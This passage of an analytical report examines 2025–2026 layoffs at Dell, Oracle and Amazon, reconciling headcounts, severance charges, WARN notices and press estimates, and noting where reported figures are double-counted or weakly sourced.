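| 2024 | 2 February 2024 | 120,000 | −13,000 (−9.8%) | $648 million | $704 million |
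| 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 108,000 | −12,000 (−10.0%) | $693 million | $807 million |
| 2026 | 30 January 2026 | 97,000 | −11,000 (−10.2%) | $569 million | $671 million |

Dell's workforce shrank by 36,000 people, or 27%, in three years. Rounding could easily explain the slight apparent rise in the yearly percentages. Because the headcounts are rounded to the nearest thousand, the fall in fiscal 2026 could be anywhere from 9.3% to 11.1%.

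Dell's severance costs don't closely follow the fall in its headcount. They rose by 7% in fiscal 2025, although the headcount fell by less than it had the year before. In fiscal 2026 they dropped by 18%, although the headcount fell by almost as much as in fiscal 2025.

Singh reports a decline of only about 5% for fiscal 2024, which doesn't fit the series. The 5% probably refers to a job cut that Dell announced in early 2023, which Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* (2026) also mentions. A 5% cut to 133,000 employees would be about 6,650 jobs, roughly half of the 13,000 by which the headcount then fell. The rest must have been further layoffs or employees who left and weren't replaced.

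Dell's US workforce probably shrank at about the same rate as the whole company, judging by the retirement contributions in its 10-K. Dell matches what its US employees save in their 401(k) plans, up to 6% of pay and $7,500 a year. Its contributions fell 8%, from $238 million in fiscal 2024 to $218 million the next year, and then 9%, to $198 million. This evidence is indirect, because the contributions also depend on pay and on how much each employee saves.

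### How much of the fall belongs to 2026

Only about four weeks of Dell's fiscal 2026 were in calendar 2026. If headcount fell at a steady pace, Dell lost about 900 of the 11,000 jobs in January 2026 and the rest in 2025.

Severance costs give a rough check on this. Dell's quarterly results include severance in a line called "other corporate expenses", along with items such as payroll taxes on employees' shares. From May 2025 to January 2026 that line came to $437 million, and severance alone came to $439 million. The other items evidently nearly cancelled each other out, so the line is a fair substitute for severance over those nine months.

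From November to January the line was $132 million, equal to 23% of the severance for the whole year. If the jobs went in step with the charges, about 2,550 of the 11,000 went in that quarter. Even if all of those people left in January, more than three-quarters of the fall would belong to 2025. (Some people who left in January may have been in earlier charges, so this isn't a strict limit.)

The only specific round of layoffs in the news also dates from 2025. In September, DoNews' *戴尔科技*, a Chinese news site's page about Dell, reported layoffs in the storage and PC businesses in Shanghai and Xiamen. It described them as Dell's third round in China in about three months but didn't give the number of jobs lost.

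Dell rarely publicises its job cuts. In March, The American Bazaar, a US news site, described the company as less open about them than its peers, and contrasted it with Atlassian and Block, whose chief executives had sent memos about theirs. This may be why the 2026 ranking used Dell's yearly headcount, which was published long after most of the departures.

### Why the number of layoffs is unknown

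In its 10-K, Dell attributes its smaller workforce to "employee reorganizations, limitation of external hiring, and other actions" taken to match spending with its priorities. Singh reports much the same measures for the previous year.

A reorganisation can end a person's job or move them to another one, while a limit on outside hiring lays nobody off. "Other actions" could mean almost anything. Dell doesn't say how many jobs each measure removed. When CRN asked about the fall, the company said only that it was always assessing its business to remain competitive.

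Dell had an average of about 102,500 employees over the year. If, for example, 5% of them resigned or retired, about 5,100 people would have left that way. Dell would then have laid off about 5,900 people if it hired no one, or 11,000 if it replaced everyone who left by choice. Dell says it was limiting outside hiring, so the number of layoffs in this example was probably below 11,000, though Dell may still have hired some people.

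Dell's $569 million severance bill rules out a very low number of layoffs. If 10% of employees had left by choice and Dell had hired no one, it would have needed only about 750 layoffs, and the average cost of about $760,000 each isn't believable. The bill can't narrow the range much further because Dell doesn't publish an average. The same amount would cover about 14,000 people at $40,000 each or about 7,000 at $80,000 each.

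The sale of Secureworks, a cybersecurity company, may also account for some of the fall. Dell's balance sheet for 31 January 2025 still included Secureworks as a business held for sale. Dell's 10-K uses "we" for the parent company and its consolidated subsidiaries, so if the previous year's report did the same, the 108,000 included Secureworks staff. The transfer of those staff probably explains at most a small part of the 11,000, because the buyer paid only about $0.9 billion for the company.

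Bob Venero, whose company resells Dell products, gave CRN another explanation. He called the smaller workforce "rightsizing" and pointed to the sale of VMware, a software company, to Broadcom in November 2023. VMware was no longer a Dell subsidiary by then, so the loss of VMware's own employees can't have reduced Dell's headcount. The sale could still have reduced it indirectly, because Dell stopped distributing VMware's standalone products in March 2024 and presumably needed fewer people to sell and support them. Revenue in the part of Dell's accounts that includes those products fell from $5.6 billion to $1.7 billion in two years.

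### Record sales with fewer employees

Dell's headcount fell despite strong sales. Revenue rose 19% to a record $113.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and operating income rose 31%. Most of the growth came from AI servers.

| Fiscal year | AI server revenue | Total revenue | Year-end employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | $88.4 billion | 120,000 | $737,000 |
| 2025 | $9.3 billion | $95.6 billion | 108,000 | $885,000 |
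| 2026 | $24.7 billion | $113.5 billion | 97,000 | $1,170,000 |

AI servers accounted for $15.4 billion of the $18.0 billion increase in revenue in fiscal 2026, or 86%.

Revenue per employee rose by 32% that year, but this overstates how much more each employee produced. Dell buys expensive components for its AI servers and passes their cost on to customers, so much of the extra revenue goes to suppliers. Gross margin, or revenue minus the direct cost of the goods and services sold, rose by only 7%. Gross margin per employee rose by 19%, from about $197,000 to $234,000, partly because Dell had fewer employees.

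Dell's savings on staff have been modest. The company reported that selling, general and administrative expenses fell by $536 million, or 4%, and lower severance charges account for $122 million of that. Spending on research and development rose by 3%.

Timing explains less at Dell than at Oracle. Dell's headcount had also fallen by 10% the year before, so its average workforce over the year, like its year-end workforce, was about 10% smaller. Yet total operating expenses fell by only 3%. Some of these expenses are unrelated to staff, and Dell counts the pay of many service and factory workers elsewhere, but the remaining office staff may also have cost more per person.

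The severance charges suggest which kinds of jobs went.

| Severance booked for | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, general and administrative | $522 million | $419 million | $297 million |
| Cost of revenue, such as service and production | $86 million | $155 million | $142 million |
| Research and development | $40 million | $119 million | $130 million |

Sales and administrative staff accounted for 81% of the cost in fiscal 2024 but only 52% two years later, while the share for research and development rose from 6% to 23%. So the cuts spread to engineers, even as the research budget grew. Engineers may receive larger payments, so their share of the jobs cut could be smaller than their share of the cost.

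### Cuts since January 2026

Dell kept cutting jobs after the period that the 11,000 figure covers. Dell Technologies' *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ended 1 May shows $227 million in severance charges, up 75% from $130 million a year earlier, and attributes them to "workforce reduction activities". Charges for service and production staff rose the most, from $30 million to $81 million.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Dell SEC filing signals more workforce cuts as severance costs climb*, quotes a post on X that took these figures as proof of more layoffs to come. According to the post, Dell had spent $227 million on severance in 13 weeks and set aside $242 million more. Both parts are misleading. Dell booked $227 million but paid only $121 million, well below the $217 million it paid in the same quarter of 2025. And most of the $242 million is the same money:

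$136 million owed in January + $227 million booked − $121 million paid = $242 million owed in May

Adding $227 million to $242 million would count up to $227 million twice.

Severance had sped up, as the post claimed. Dell books severance once employees will probably be entitled to it and the amount can be estimated, so many of the employees covered by the $242 million had probably not left by 1 May, or had left but not been paid in full. Chowdhury notes that Dell had announced no new round of job cuts, but in the 10-Q Dell says it expects further reorganisations and limits on outside hiring during the year.

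For the next quarter, which ended on 31 July, Dell Technologies (2026) reported "other corporate expenses" of $264 million, up from $207 million. If nearly all of this was severance, as in most of the previous year, Dell booked about $490 million of severance in six months, or about 86% of the total for the whole of fiscal 2026. If the other items cost as much as they had in the quarter to 1 May, the six-month figure was about $425 million, or about 75%.

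Dell booked about $52,000 in severance for each net job lost in fiscal 2026. At the same ratio, $425 million to $490 million in severance would correspond to 8,200 to 9,500 jobs. Adding about 900 for January gives roughly 9,100 to 10,400 for the first seven months of 2026. Dell may therefore still belong near the top of a 2026 ranking, but for different job cuts from those in the tracker's 11,000.

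That estimate is very rough. The ratio depends on how many people resigned and how many Dell hired, and both numbers may have changed. Service and production staff may also receive smaller payments than engineers, in which case the same money would cover more people. Some of the people covered by the charges may not leave until much later.

Dell's hiring may have changed a lot, because its business is growing far faster than in 2025. Its revenue from AI servers was $22 billion in the quarter to the end of October, up 291%, according to TechRepublic's *Dell Q3 FY27 AI Server Revenue Hits $22B as Backlog Tops $132B* (2026). Dell now expects $78 billion in AI server revenue for the fiscal year, up from the $50 billion it forecast in February. Its research and development expenses rose by 41% in the quarter to July. Much of this may be higher bonuses, since Dell attributed a 22% rise in the previous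 quarter mainly to variable pay, but some could be the cost of new engineers.

Dell doesn't publish the number of people it lays off in a calendar year, so an exact figure for 2026 isn't available. The nearest substitute will be the change from 97,000 to its headcount on 29 January 2027, which should appear in its next 10-K in about March. That change will cover eleven months of 2026, while the current figure covers only one. It will still be a net figure, so heavy hiring could hide many of the layoffs.

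## Oracle's rounds of cuts as reported by the press and employees

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta publicised their large job cuts, but Oracle did not, as Halverson noted in *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It’s Blaming AI* (2026). Oracle gave numbers for individual rounds in the WARN notices that the law requires for US sites. Most of the other figures come from unnamed sources, employees' posts and analysts.

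| Date | Place | Jobs | Source of the number | Confirmed by Oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 August 2025 | California and Seattle | 450 | WARN notices | Yes |
| 2 September 2025 | California and Seattle | 355 | WARN notices | Yes |
| 5 September 2025 | Worldwide | more than 3,000, including 404 in Romania | EU restructuring database | Unclear |
| 31 March 2026 | Worldwide | "thousands" | two people who spoke to CNBC | No |
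| 31 March–2 April 2026 | Four US states | 1,778 | WARN notices | Yes |
| 31 March 2026 | India | about 12,000 | two laid-off employees | No |
| Late June 2026 | Romania | about 600 | a private firm's tally | No known statement |
| 1 September 2026 | India | about 3,000 | Economic Times report | No |
| 14–15 September 2026 | Worldwide | from 3,000 to 10,000 | press reports with unnamed sources | No |

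Some of the rows overlap, so the numbers can't be added up.

### August to October 2025

The Information reported in July 2025 that Oracle planned thousands of job cuts after discussing $1 billion in savings. When the US layoffs began, its source didn't say how many jobs were being cut but expected cuts in Canada, India and parts of Europe to follow.

Oracle's first notices covered 289 jobs in three San Francisco Bay Area counties and 161 in Seattle, according to *Oracle America* on US WARN layoff notices, an online collection of state filings. GeekWire cited a report that the cuts affected cloud infrastructure teams, including data centre technicians and project managers for AI. Oracle was advertising 235 jobs in Seattle at the time.

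On 2 September, Oracle gave notice of another 254 cuts in California and 101 in Seattle, followed by nine more in early October. The Register's *Oracle cuts more jobs in California, Washington, and beyond* quoted one laid-off person's guess that at least 1,000 employees had lost their jobs. Oracle also laid off staff in Kansas City at the former campus of Cerner, a health records company it bought in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle lays off staff at former Cerner campus*. Oracle didn't respond to either outlet.

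Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025) gives the highest figure for these months, "more than 3,000" jobs across the United States, India, the Philippines, Canada and Romania. Eurofound describes this as a plan Oracle announced, but its database draws on national media as well as company websites, so the number may come from press reports. The US notices account for 814 jobs, about a quarter of that figure.

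### The emails of 31 March 2026

Bloomberg reported early in March that Oracle was planning thousands of job cuts across several divisions and had frozen hiring in its cloud unit (Ford, 2026, *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*). On 31 March, employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and elsewhere received emails from "Oracle Leadership" at about 6 a.m. local time, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026). The emails said that Oracle had eliminated their roles and that this was their last working day.

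Oracle's layoff email asked employees for a private address because they were about to lose their work accounts, according to heise online's *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (2026). Oracle then cut off their access to its systems. One employee described "no call from HR, no manager loop-in", The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Two sources told CNBC that the layoffs numbered in the thousands but gave no more precise figure, and Oracle declined to comment, according to RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026).

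Business Today's *‘Build more with fewer people’* (2026) reports that some managers described the departures as performance-based. But the emails gave the reason as a "broader organisational change", which is consistent with a layoff.

### Where the 30,000 came from

The investment bank TD Cowen published its estimate about two months before the emails. Capacity (2026), a trade publication, reported on 2 February that Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs to help pay for data centres. The bank thought Oracle could raise money in several ways, including cutting jobs and selling Cerner.

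In mid-March, BenefitsPRO's *Oracle's potential mass layoff signals an AI trade-off* (2026) reported that Oracle was still considering cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs. Oracle's executives neither confirmed nor denied the cuts on that month's earnings call.

When the emails went out, reporters had confirmation of "thousands" of layoffs and a forecast with a precise range, and many combined the two. The Next Web used "up to 30,000" in its headline, although the article attributed the estimate to TD Cowen and added that Oracle had not confirmed a total. *Oracle slashes thousands of jobs to fuel AI infrastructure buildout* described reductions "confirmed by CNBC" as reportedly totaling 20,000 to 30,000, but CNBC's sources had given no such range. The news agency PTI then stated as fact that Oracle had fired around 30,000 people, in a story Free Press Journal ran as *Oracle Corporation Fires Up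 To 30,000 Employees; India Layoffs Estimated At 12,000* (2026).

Layoffs.fyi adopted the figure within a week. Its total for the year was 40,482 jobs on 31 March, according to Business Today's *Oracle lays off thousands globally, India cuts may reach 12,000* (2026), and had risen to 71,447 by 7 April. Oracle's entry accounts for almost all of the increase.

The origin of the range's lower figure, 10,000, is less clear. International Business Times UK's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) had "10,000+" in its headline, which is consistent with CNBC's "thousands". The range of 10,000 to 30,000 that Engadget later quoted therefore seems to combine a loose minimum with the top of a forecast. None of these reports includes a count of the people who received the email.

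A single round of 30,000 cuts would also be harder to reconcile with Oracle's net loss of 21,000 employees than 30,000 cuts over the whole year, because the autumn 2025 cuts would then add to the 30,000 instead of being part of it.

### US sites and job types

The WARN notices for the March round are the best evidence of who lost their jobs, but they cover only part of the United States. The table combines the state filings with the letter Oracle (2026) sent to Missouri. The last column counts software and applications developers and their managers where job titles are available.

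| Site | Jobs | Developers and their managers |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, Missouri | 539 | 98 (18%) |
| Seattle and remote staff, Washington | 475 | more than 278 |
| Redwood City area, California | 310 | |
| Santa Clara, California | 184 | |
| Pleasanton, California | 158 | 123 (78%) |
| Westchester, New York | 62 | |
| Los Angeles County, California | 50 | |
| **Total** | **1,778** | |

Developers made up a clear majority of the jobs cut in Pleasanton, according to Pleasanton Weekly, and in Seattle, according to *Oracle cuts 491 jobs in Washington state as it embraces AI-led engineering* (Stiffler, 2026). The Kansas City cuts were much more mixed and included nearly 70 sales staff, about 60 consultants, 48 programme managers and 44 product managers.

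Stiffler's article gives 491 jobs for Washington because Oracle's original notice did. The state seems to have lowered the number later. Halverson's total of 741 Seattle layoffs between August and March equals the sum of the four notices in the state filings if the last one is 475. RTÉ reported that Oracle described the cuts there as a "reduction in force and other terminations", so a few of those people may not strictly have been laid off.

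The true US total is higher than 1,778. The law doesn't require a notice for every small layoff, and the collection of state filings omits the Kansas City letter and has no Oracle notices from Texas, where the company has its headquarters.

The 21,000 figure may leave out at least 1,239 people covered by the notices. They stopped work on 31 March but were not due to leave formally until 1 June in Washington and California, and 1 July in New York. Oracle counted its staff on 31 May, the last day of its fiscal year, and may have included them as employees.

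The opening headcount wouldn't offset this, because the only US notice pending a year earlier covered 65 jobs in Alabama. But if Oracle counted everyone on notice, nearly all of the 9,000 fall in its US workforce must have come from resignations, unreplaced retirements and layoffs without a listed notice. More likely, Oracle had already removed at least some of these people from its headcount.

### Which units lost people

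Posts on LinkedIn pointed to cuts in Oracle Health (the former Cerner), sales, cloud, customer success and NetSuite, which sells business software to smaller companies. Business Today reported that the NetSuite cuts included jobs at NetSuite's development centre in India. People Matters' *India may have absorbed over half of Oracle’s 21,000 job cuts* (2026), based on employees' accounts and trade reports, also listed cloud support teams and consultants who install Oracle's business software.

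LinkedIn posts are decent evidence that a unit lost people, since the people posting usually give their names and former jobs, but they are not a reliable count of the losses because not everyone posts.

Official documents support some of the list. The job titles in Oracle's Kansas City letter include five clinical terminologists and a physician solution executive. These roles fit Oracle Health, as does the site. The same letter and the 19% fall in Oracle's sales and marketing staff support the reports of cuts in sales. There is no comparable confirmation of the reported cuts at NetSuite in India.

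The claim with the weakest evidence is that some teams in Oracle's Revenue and Health Sciences unit and its SaaS and Virtual Operations Services unit lost at least 30% of their staff. It comes from posts on Reddit and Blind, an anonymous forum for employees. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) repeated the claim in June, based on the same posts.

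### Severance, shares and notice

Oracle's US severance was four weeks of base pay for the first year of service and one week for each further year, up to 26 weeks, People Matters reported. Someone with ten years at the company would get 13 weeks' pay. Oracle also paid for one month of health cover. Employees had to sign their termination papers before receiving any severance.

In India, Oracle offered 15 days' pay per year of service, a month's notice pay and two more months' salary, which comes to about eight months' pay for someone with ten years' service. It also offered unpaid wages, pay for unused leave and any statutory gratuity. The package was only for people who agreed to resign "voluntarily and amicably", according to Free Press Journal. Oracle may therefore have recorded many of its Indian layoffs as resignations, which would make any official count of layoffs there too low.

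Employees also objected to losing shares. Part of their pay is stock that vests, or becomes theirs, only if they stay until a set date. Oracle didn't bring those dates forward for people it laid off, so they lost any unvested shares, which for a long-serving engineer could easily be worth more than the severance. At least 90 employees signed a petition for better terms, according to People Matters, which reported no reply from Oracle.

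Strauss Borrelli (2026), a law firm looking for clients among the 539 people in Kansas City, is investigating whether Oracle gave them less than the 60 days' notice that the WARN Act requires. According to Oracle's letter, it notified employees between 27 and 31 March and set their employment to end between 26 May and 1 June, at least the required 60 days later. The firm would have a stronger case if Oracle had stopped paying people on their last working day.

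Oracle declined to comment on the Kansas City layoffs, according to KSHB's local television report *Oracle laying off more than 500 Kansas City workers*. The company does not seem to have responded publicly to the law firm.

The All India IT and ITES Employees' Union accused Oracle of using restructuring to justify job losses despite strong results, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle India Cuts Jobs Again; Back-Office & Product Engineering Roles Worst Hit* (2026).

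### Cuts after May 2026

Oracle's later cuts are not part of the 21,000, which covers only the year to 31 May 2026.

The first of them was the Romanian round of around 600 job cuts, which led TradingPlatforms to raise its Oracle figure by only 500. The difference is unexplained, and no known statement from Oracle supports either number.

In August, Business Insider reported that Oracle had asked managers to choose people for another round of cuts. On 1 September, The Economic Times reported around 3,000 cuts in India, according to Chowdhury's *Oracle layoffs in India today?* (2026). About two weeks later, employees received emails much like those sent in March. Some lost access to Oracle's systems before the email arrived, according to Business Standard's *Oracle begins fresh layoffs as AI infrastructure spending keeps rising* (2026). The severance formula was nearly the same as in the spring.

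Estimates of this round vary as widely as those for March. The Pioneer's *Oracle begins a fresh round of layoffs in India* (2026) collected several of them:

- Business Today reported more than 3,000 people laid off worldwide so far.
- Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site, reported that Oracle's headcount had fallen by at least 5,000 to 6,000 over one weekend.
- Moneycontrol also cited internal estimates of 7,000 to 10,000 cuts in total.

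The three accounts could all be right if they describe different stages of the same round, but Oracle has confirmed none of them. Oracle added $700 million to its restructuring estimate on 11 September, which makes a round of thousands of job cuts plausible.

Current and former employees estimated 2,000 to 2,500 layoffs in India alone, while others put the number at 3,000 to 4,000, according to The New Indian Express' *Oracle India layoffs may affect up to 2,500 employees* (2026). These estimates probably cover the same cuts that the Economic Times had reported two weeks earlier, so adding them to its figure of 3,000 would count many people twice.

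Millward (2026), in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, reviewed dozens of LinkedIn posts and found cuts in NetSuite, the former Cerner business and cloud infrastructure. In India, Moneycontrol's sources said product engineering lost the most people and support relatively few, but The Economic Times listed support among the most exposed jobs.

The Pioneer reported that Oracle also withdrew job offers to new graduates in India. This reduces its future headcount but is not a layoff.

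### The 12,000 cuts in India

PTI's figure of 12,000 cuts in India in March came from two people who had lost their jobs. One of them worked in Oracle's human resources department and may have seen internal numbers. Oracle declined to comment. Among later reports, Outlook Business' *Oracle Fires 12,000 in India, More Cuts Expected Within a Month* (2026) cited PTI, and People Matters described the number as an unconfirmed estimate from other reports.

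The figure also equals the net fall in Oracle's workforce outside the United States. If Oracle's workforce in India shrank by that much, its workforce in all the other countries together can have shrunk by at most about 1,000 people, allowing for rounding. Yet the press reported layoffs in Canada, Mexico, Uruguay, the Philippines and Romania.

PTI put Oracle's Indian workforce at about 30,000 before the cuts, which leaves about 74,000 employees in other countries outside the United States. If that group shrank by 5%, much less than the 16% drop in the United States, it would have lost 3,700 people, and India's workforce would have shrunk by about 8,300. For Oracle to have laid off 12,000 people in India, it must then have hired 3,700 more people there than it lost through resignations and retirements. That is possible, but unlikely in a year of cost cuts and a hiring freeze in the cloud unit.

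Delayed departures don't solve the problem, because India's notice period was one month and most of the people who received the email on 31 March should have left the payroll before 31 May.

The Indian headcounts in later reports also don't fit with 12,000 job cuts, which would have left about 18,000 of 30,000 employees. In September, Chowdhury still gave the total as 30,000 and calculated that 3,000 cuts would be 10% of it. Free Press Journal put the workforce at 27,000 after the September cuts, down from an earlier estimate of nearly 50,000. The 27,000 could be the old 30,000 minus the newly reported 3,000.

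The claim that India took more than half of Oracle's 21,000 job cuts is even weaker. That share comes from dividing an unconfirmed 12,000 layoffs in India by 21,000, which is a net fall in headcount. Oracle probably did lay off several thousand people in India in the spring, but 12,000 is more likely too high than too low.

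## Amazon's announced cuts

Amazon announced its two largest rounds of job cuts in messages to staff from Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, and also published them on its website. On 28 October 2025, it announced an "overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles". On 28 January 2026, it announced further cuts that would affect about 16,000 roles (Amazon, 2026).

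Amazon's figures of 14,000 and 16,000 job cuts may not measure the same thing. In October, Galetti wrote that Amazon would cut jobs in some areas and hire in others, so the 14,000 appears to be a net figure, and Amazon may have cut more jobs than that. The 16,000 figure does not subtract new hires.

Amazon treated the rounds as one programme. Galetti said in January that many teams had finished reorganising in October and that others had only just finished. At the time of the first round, Reuters reported a total target of 30,000 cuts, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, likewise calls January's cuts the second part of a 30,000-person layoff. Some employees learned of the January cuts a day early, when an executive sent a meeting invitation titled "Project Dawn" too soon. The email mentioned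 affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026).

Only the 16,000 cuts count towards 2026 in the September ranking, because Layoffs.fyi seems to date cuts by the first news of them. Counting by departure date would give a very different result, because many of the US employees in the October round formally left on or after 26 January 2026, 90 days after the announcement. WARNTracker's *Amazon Layoffs*, a collection of state notices, gives that date for cuts in Washington, California, New York and New Jersey. Its total is too high because its Washington figure is exactly double the 2,303 jobs in that state's notice. With that corrected, the notices cover about 4,500 people.

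Adding those 4,500 to the tracker's 17,267 would put Amazon at about 21,800, ahead of Oracle's 21,000. Some of the 4,500 may have found other jobs at Amazon, which would lower its total, but Oracle's total for 2026 would also be lower because much of its fall in headcount took place in 2025.

### The other 1,267 jobs

The tracker's figure is 1,267 jobs higher than the January round. Amazon made several smaller cuts before the ranking came out on 2 September. The table leaves out shop closures.

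| Date in 2026 | Cut | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Closure of a site in Lancaster, New York | 542 |
| 4 March | Robotics unit | at least 100 |
| 2 July | Homestead, Florida, logistics site | 616 |
| 2 July | Several teams in Washington state | 57 |
| 31 August | Several sites in Washington state | 121 |
| | **Total** | **at least 1,436** |

The first two rows come from LayoffCheck's *Amazon Layoffs*, which collects notices and press reports, and the Homestead figure comes from WARNTracker. The Homestead date is when departures began, and the Washington dates are when Amazon filed the notices.

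These cuts total more than the 1,267, but no combination of them gives exactly that number. Lancaster, robotics and Homestead add up to 1,258, nine too few, though the robotics figure is a minimum and an actual cut of 109 would make the sum exact. Replacing robotics with the August notice gives 1,279, twelve too many. Five numbers can be combined in so many ways that a near miss is weak evidence for any particular combination.

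Homestead is the cut most likely to be included in the 1,267. TradingPlatforms had counted 16,600 Amazon job cuts as of June, according to HR Dive, about 600 more than the January round alone. The table lists only 278 jobs outside Homestead and Lancaster, so Lee must have included at least one of those two, some of the shop closures, or a round missing from the table.

Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026) gives a total of roughly 17,250, made up of the 16,000 plus about 1,000 jobs in the stores division and 250 in devices. This total resembles the early September figure but can't explain it, because the stores and devices cuts took place in October.

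The article also mentions a round of fewer than 1,000 jobs "earlier this year" but leaves it out of the sum. This could be the October stores round listed twice. If it was separate, it could account for most of the 1,267.

### Closed shops

Amazon also decided in January to close all its Amazon Fresh grocery stores and Amazon Go convenience stores. The closures account for far more than 1,267 job losses, which are separate from the 16,000 corporate cuts, according to GeekWire.

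- **California:** 22 closure notices cover 3,855 jobs, according to LayoffCheck's list.
- **Virginia:** Five Amazon Fresh stores had 691 workers, the Miami Herald reported.
- **Washington:** One notice covers 401 jobs.
- **New York:** Two closure notices from the same week cover 115 jobs.

These cuts total 5,062 jobs. A few of the closures in California and New York may be other kinds of sites, since the list gives only addresses. The California numbers are otherwise reliable. With the office cuts there, they total 4,879, close to the Newsweek count of 4,865 that the Miami Herald cites.

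Lee can't have included most of these jobs. If he included none, adding them all would raise Amazon's total from 17,267 to about 22,300. Even if all of his extra 1,267 were shop jobs, the total would be about 21,100, still slightly above Oracle's. Amazon ranks second partly because his count leaves out people who worked in its shops.

The shop workers could reasonably be left out, because stocking shelves isn't usually considered a tech job. But Layoffs.fyi lists companies by industry, not workers by occupation, and if Homestead is in the total, Lee already counts some logistics workers. The shops may be missing because Amazon filed their notices site by site and the press reported no national total. Some shop workers may also have moved to other jobs at Amazon.

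### Software engineers in Washington state

Amazon's notices in its home state give the best evidence of which corporate jobs it cut.

| Notice filed | Jobs | Software engineers | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,303 | more than 600 (over 26%) | from 26 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | 2,198 | hundreds, the largest group | 28 April to late June |
| 2 July 2026 | 57 | 16 (28%) | by 3 August |
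| 31 August 2026 | 121 | some | 1 to 27 October |
| 2 November 2026 | 95 | not reported | 7 December to 25 January 2027 |

The October 2025 share comes from GeekWire's count of job titles. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reports that the January cuts included hundreds of software development engineers but gives no exact number. More than half of the jobs cut in January were in product and engineering teams, but these teams also include programme managers and technical product managers, so the share of people who wrote software may have been less than half.

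Engineers' share of Amazon's Washington cuts, about a quarter, doesn't show that the company singled them out. They may make up a quarter or more of its corporate staff in the state, in which case they were no more likely than other corporate staff to lose their jobs. Amazon doesn't seem to publish that figure. Software developers and their managers made up more than half of Oracle's March cuts in Washington.

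In October, Amazon also cut jobs in legal, tax, advertising sales and its games division. The January list has few jobs in these areas and is more concentrated in the main technology teams. It includes many middle and senior managers, which fits Galetti's stated aim of removing management layers.

The January notice also shows that Washington's 2,200 job cuts were part of the 16,000, not in addition to them as Mullick reported. GeekWire and Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs* both describe them that way. Amazon listed the 401 shop jobs in a separate notice filed two days earlier, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations*, so the 2,198 doesn't include them.

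Amazon may have cut a slightly smaller share of its corporate jobs in Washington than elsewhere. Washington had about 65,000 of the company's corporate employees before the 2025 layoffs, KIRO 7 reported. The two large notices cover 4,501 jobs, or 7% of that total, while the 30,000 cuts were nearly 9% of corporate staff worldwide.

Outside Washington, LayoffCheck lists 1,024 office jobs cut in California in the January round, mostly in Silicon Valley, and 135 in New York City. Together with the Washington cuts, these make up about 3,360 of the 16,000 jobs, or 21%. The rest were in other countries or states, or at sites with too few cuts to require a notice.

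An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the 57 jobs in the July notice came from several businesses, most of which had cut fewer than five people. Amazon had to file the notice because Washington requires one when an employer lays off more than 50 people in the state within 30 days. Similar cuts in places with fewer Amazon staff could easily go unreported, so any total for the company is probably a little low.

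### The Homestead warehouse

Unlike the corporate rounds, the cut at Homestead, south of Miami, comes from Amazon converting a two-year-old warehouse from a shipping centre into a full-scale fulfilment centre, where workers store, pick and pack orders. Amazon plans to reopen the site in mid-to-late 2028 and expects around 1,000 jobs to return, Gulf News reported.

If that happens, the site will have about 400 more jobs than before, but two years is too long for most of the laid-off workers to wait. It is accurate to include them in a layoff count, but the cut isn't evidence that Amazon needs fewer warehouse workers. The jobs may not return, since Amazon could change its plans before 2028.

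### Share of the workforce

The table compares the two rounds with Amazon's 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025 and with its corporate staff, which CRN and other outlets put at about 350,000.

| Round | Jobs | Share of corporate staff | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January 2026 | 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both | 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

The percentages differ so much because only about 22% of Amazon's employees are corporate staff. Most of the other 1.2 million work in warehouses, delivery and shops, and the two announced rounds didn't affect them. The shop closures, Homestead and Lancaster account for about 6,200 job losses, or 0.5% of that group. Office workers at Amazon were therefore far more likely to lose their jobs than warehouse workers.

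The corporate share is the less exact of the two because it relies on a rounded press figure of 350,000 corporate employees, which CRN was still using in February, after the October cuts. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs as AI Drives Shift* (2026) puts the two rounds at 10% of the corporate workforce, which would mean only 300,000 corporate employees.

As a share of its corporate workforce, Amazon's cuts (8.6%) are closer to the net falls of 10% at Dell and 13% at Oracle. But Amazon kept hiring in some areas, so its corporate workforce probably shrank by less than 8.6%.

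### Severance and moves within Amazon

In both rounds, Amazon offered most affected US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Those who didn't find or want one were to get severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and, where applicable, health insurance. Neither message gives amounts. In October, Amazon told people their employment would end after a "non-working period", according to Reuters. In January, it gave employees in Washington at least 90 days' notice, although federal law requires only 60.

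Amazon booked $1.8 billion of estimated severance in the third quarter of 2025. That is about $129,000 for each of October's 14,000 job cuts, whereas the full year's $2.7 billion spread over 30,000 jobs is $90,000 each. The third-quarter charge therefore probably covered some of the January cuts too, which would fit the reported target of 30,000.

Neither average is a reliable estimate of what people received. The $2.7 billion may include severance for other cuts in 2025, and Amazon had to estimate how many people would find new jobs inside the company and not need severance.

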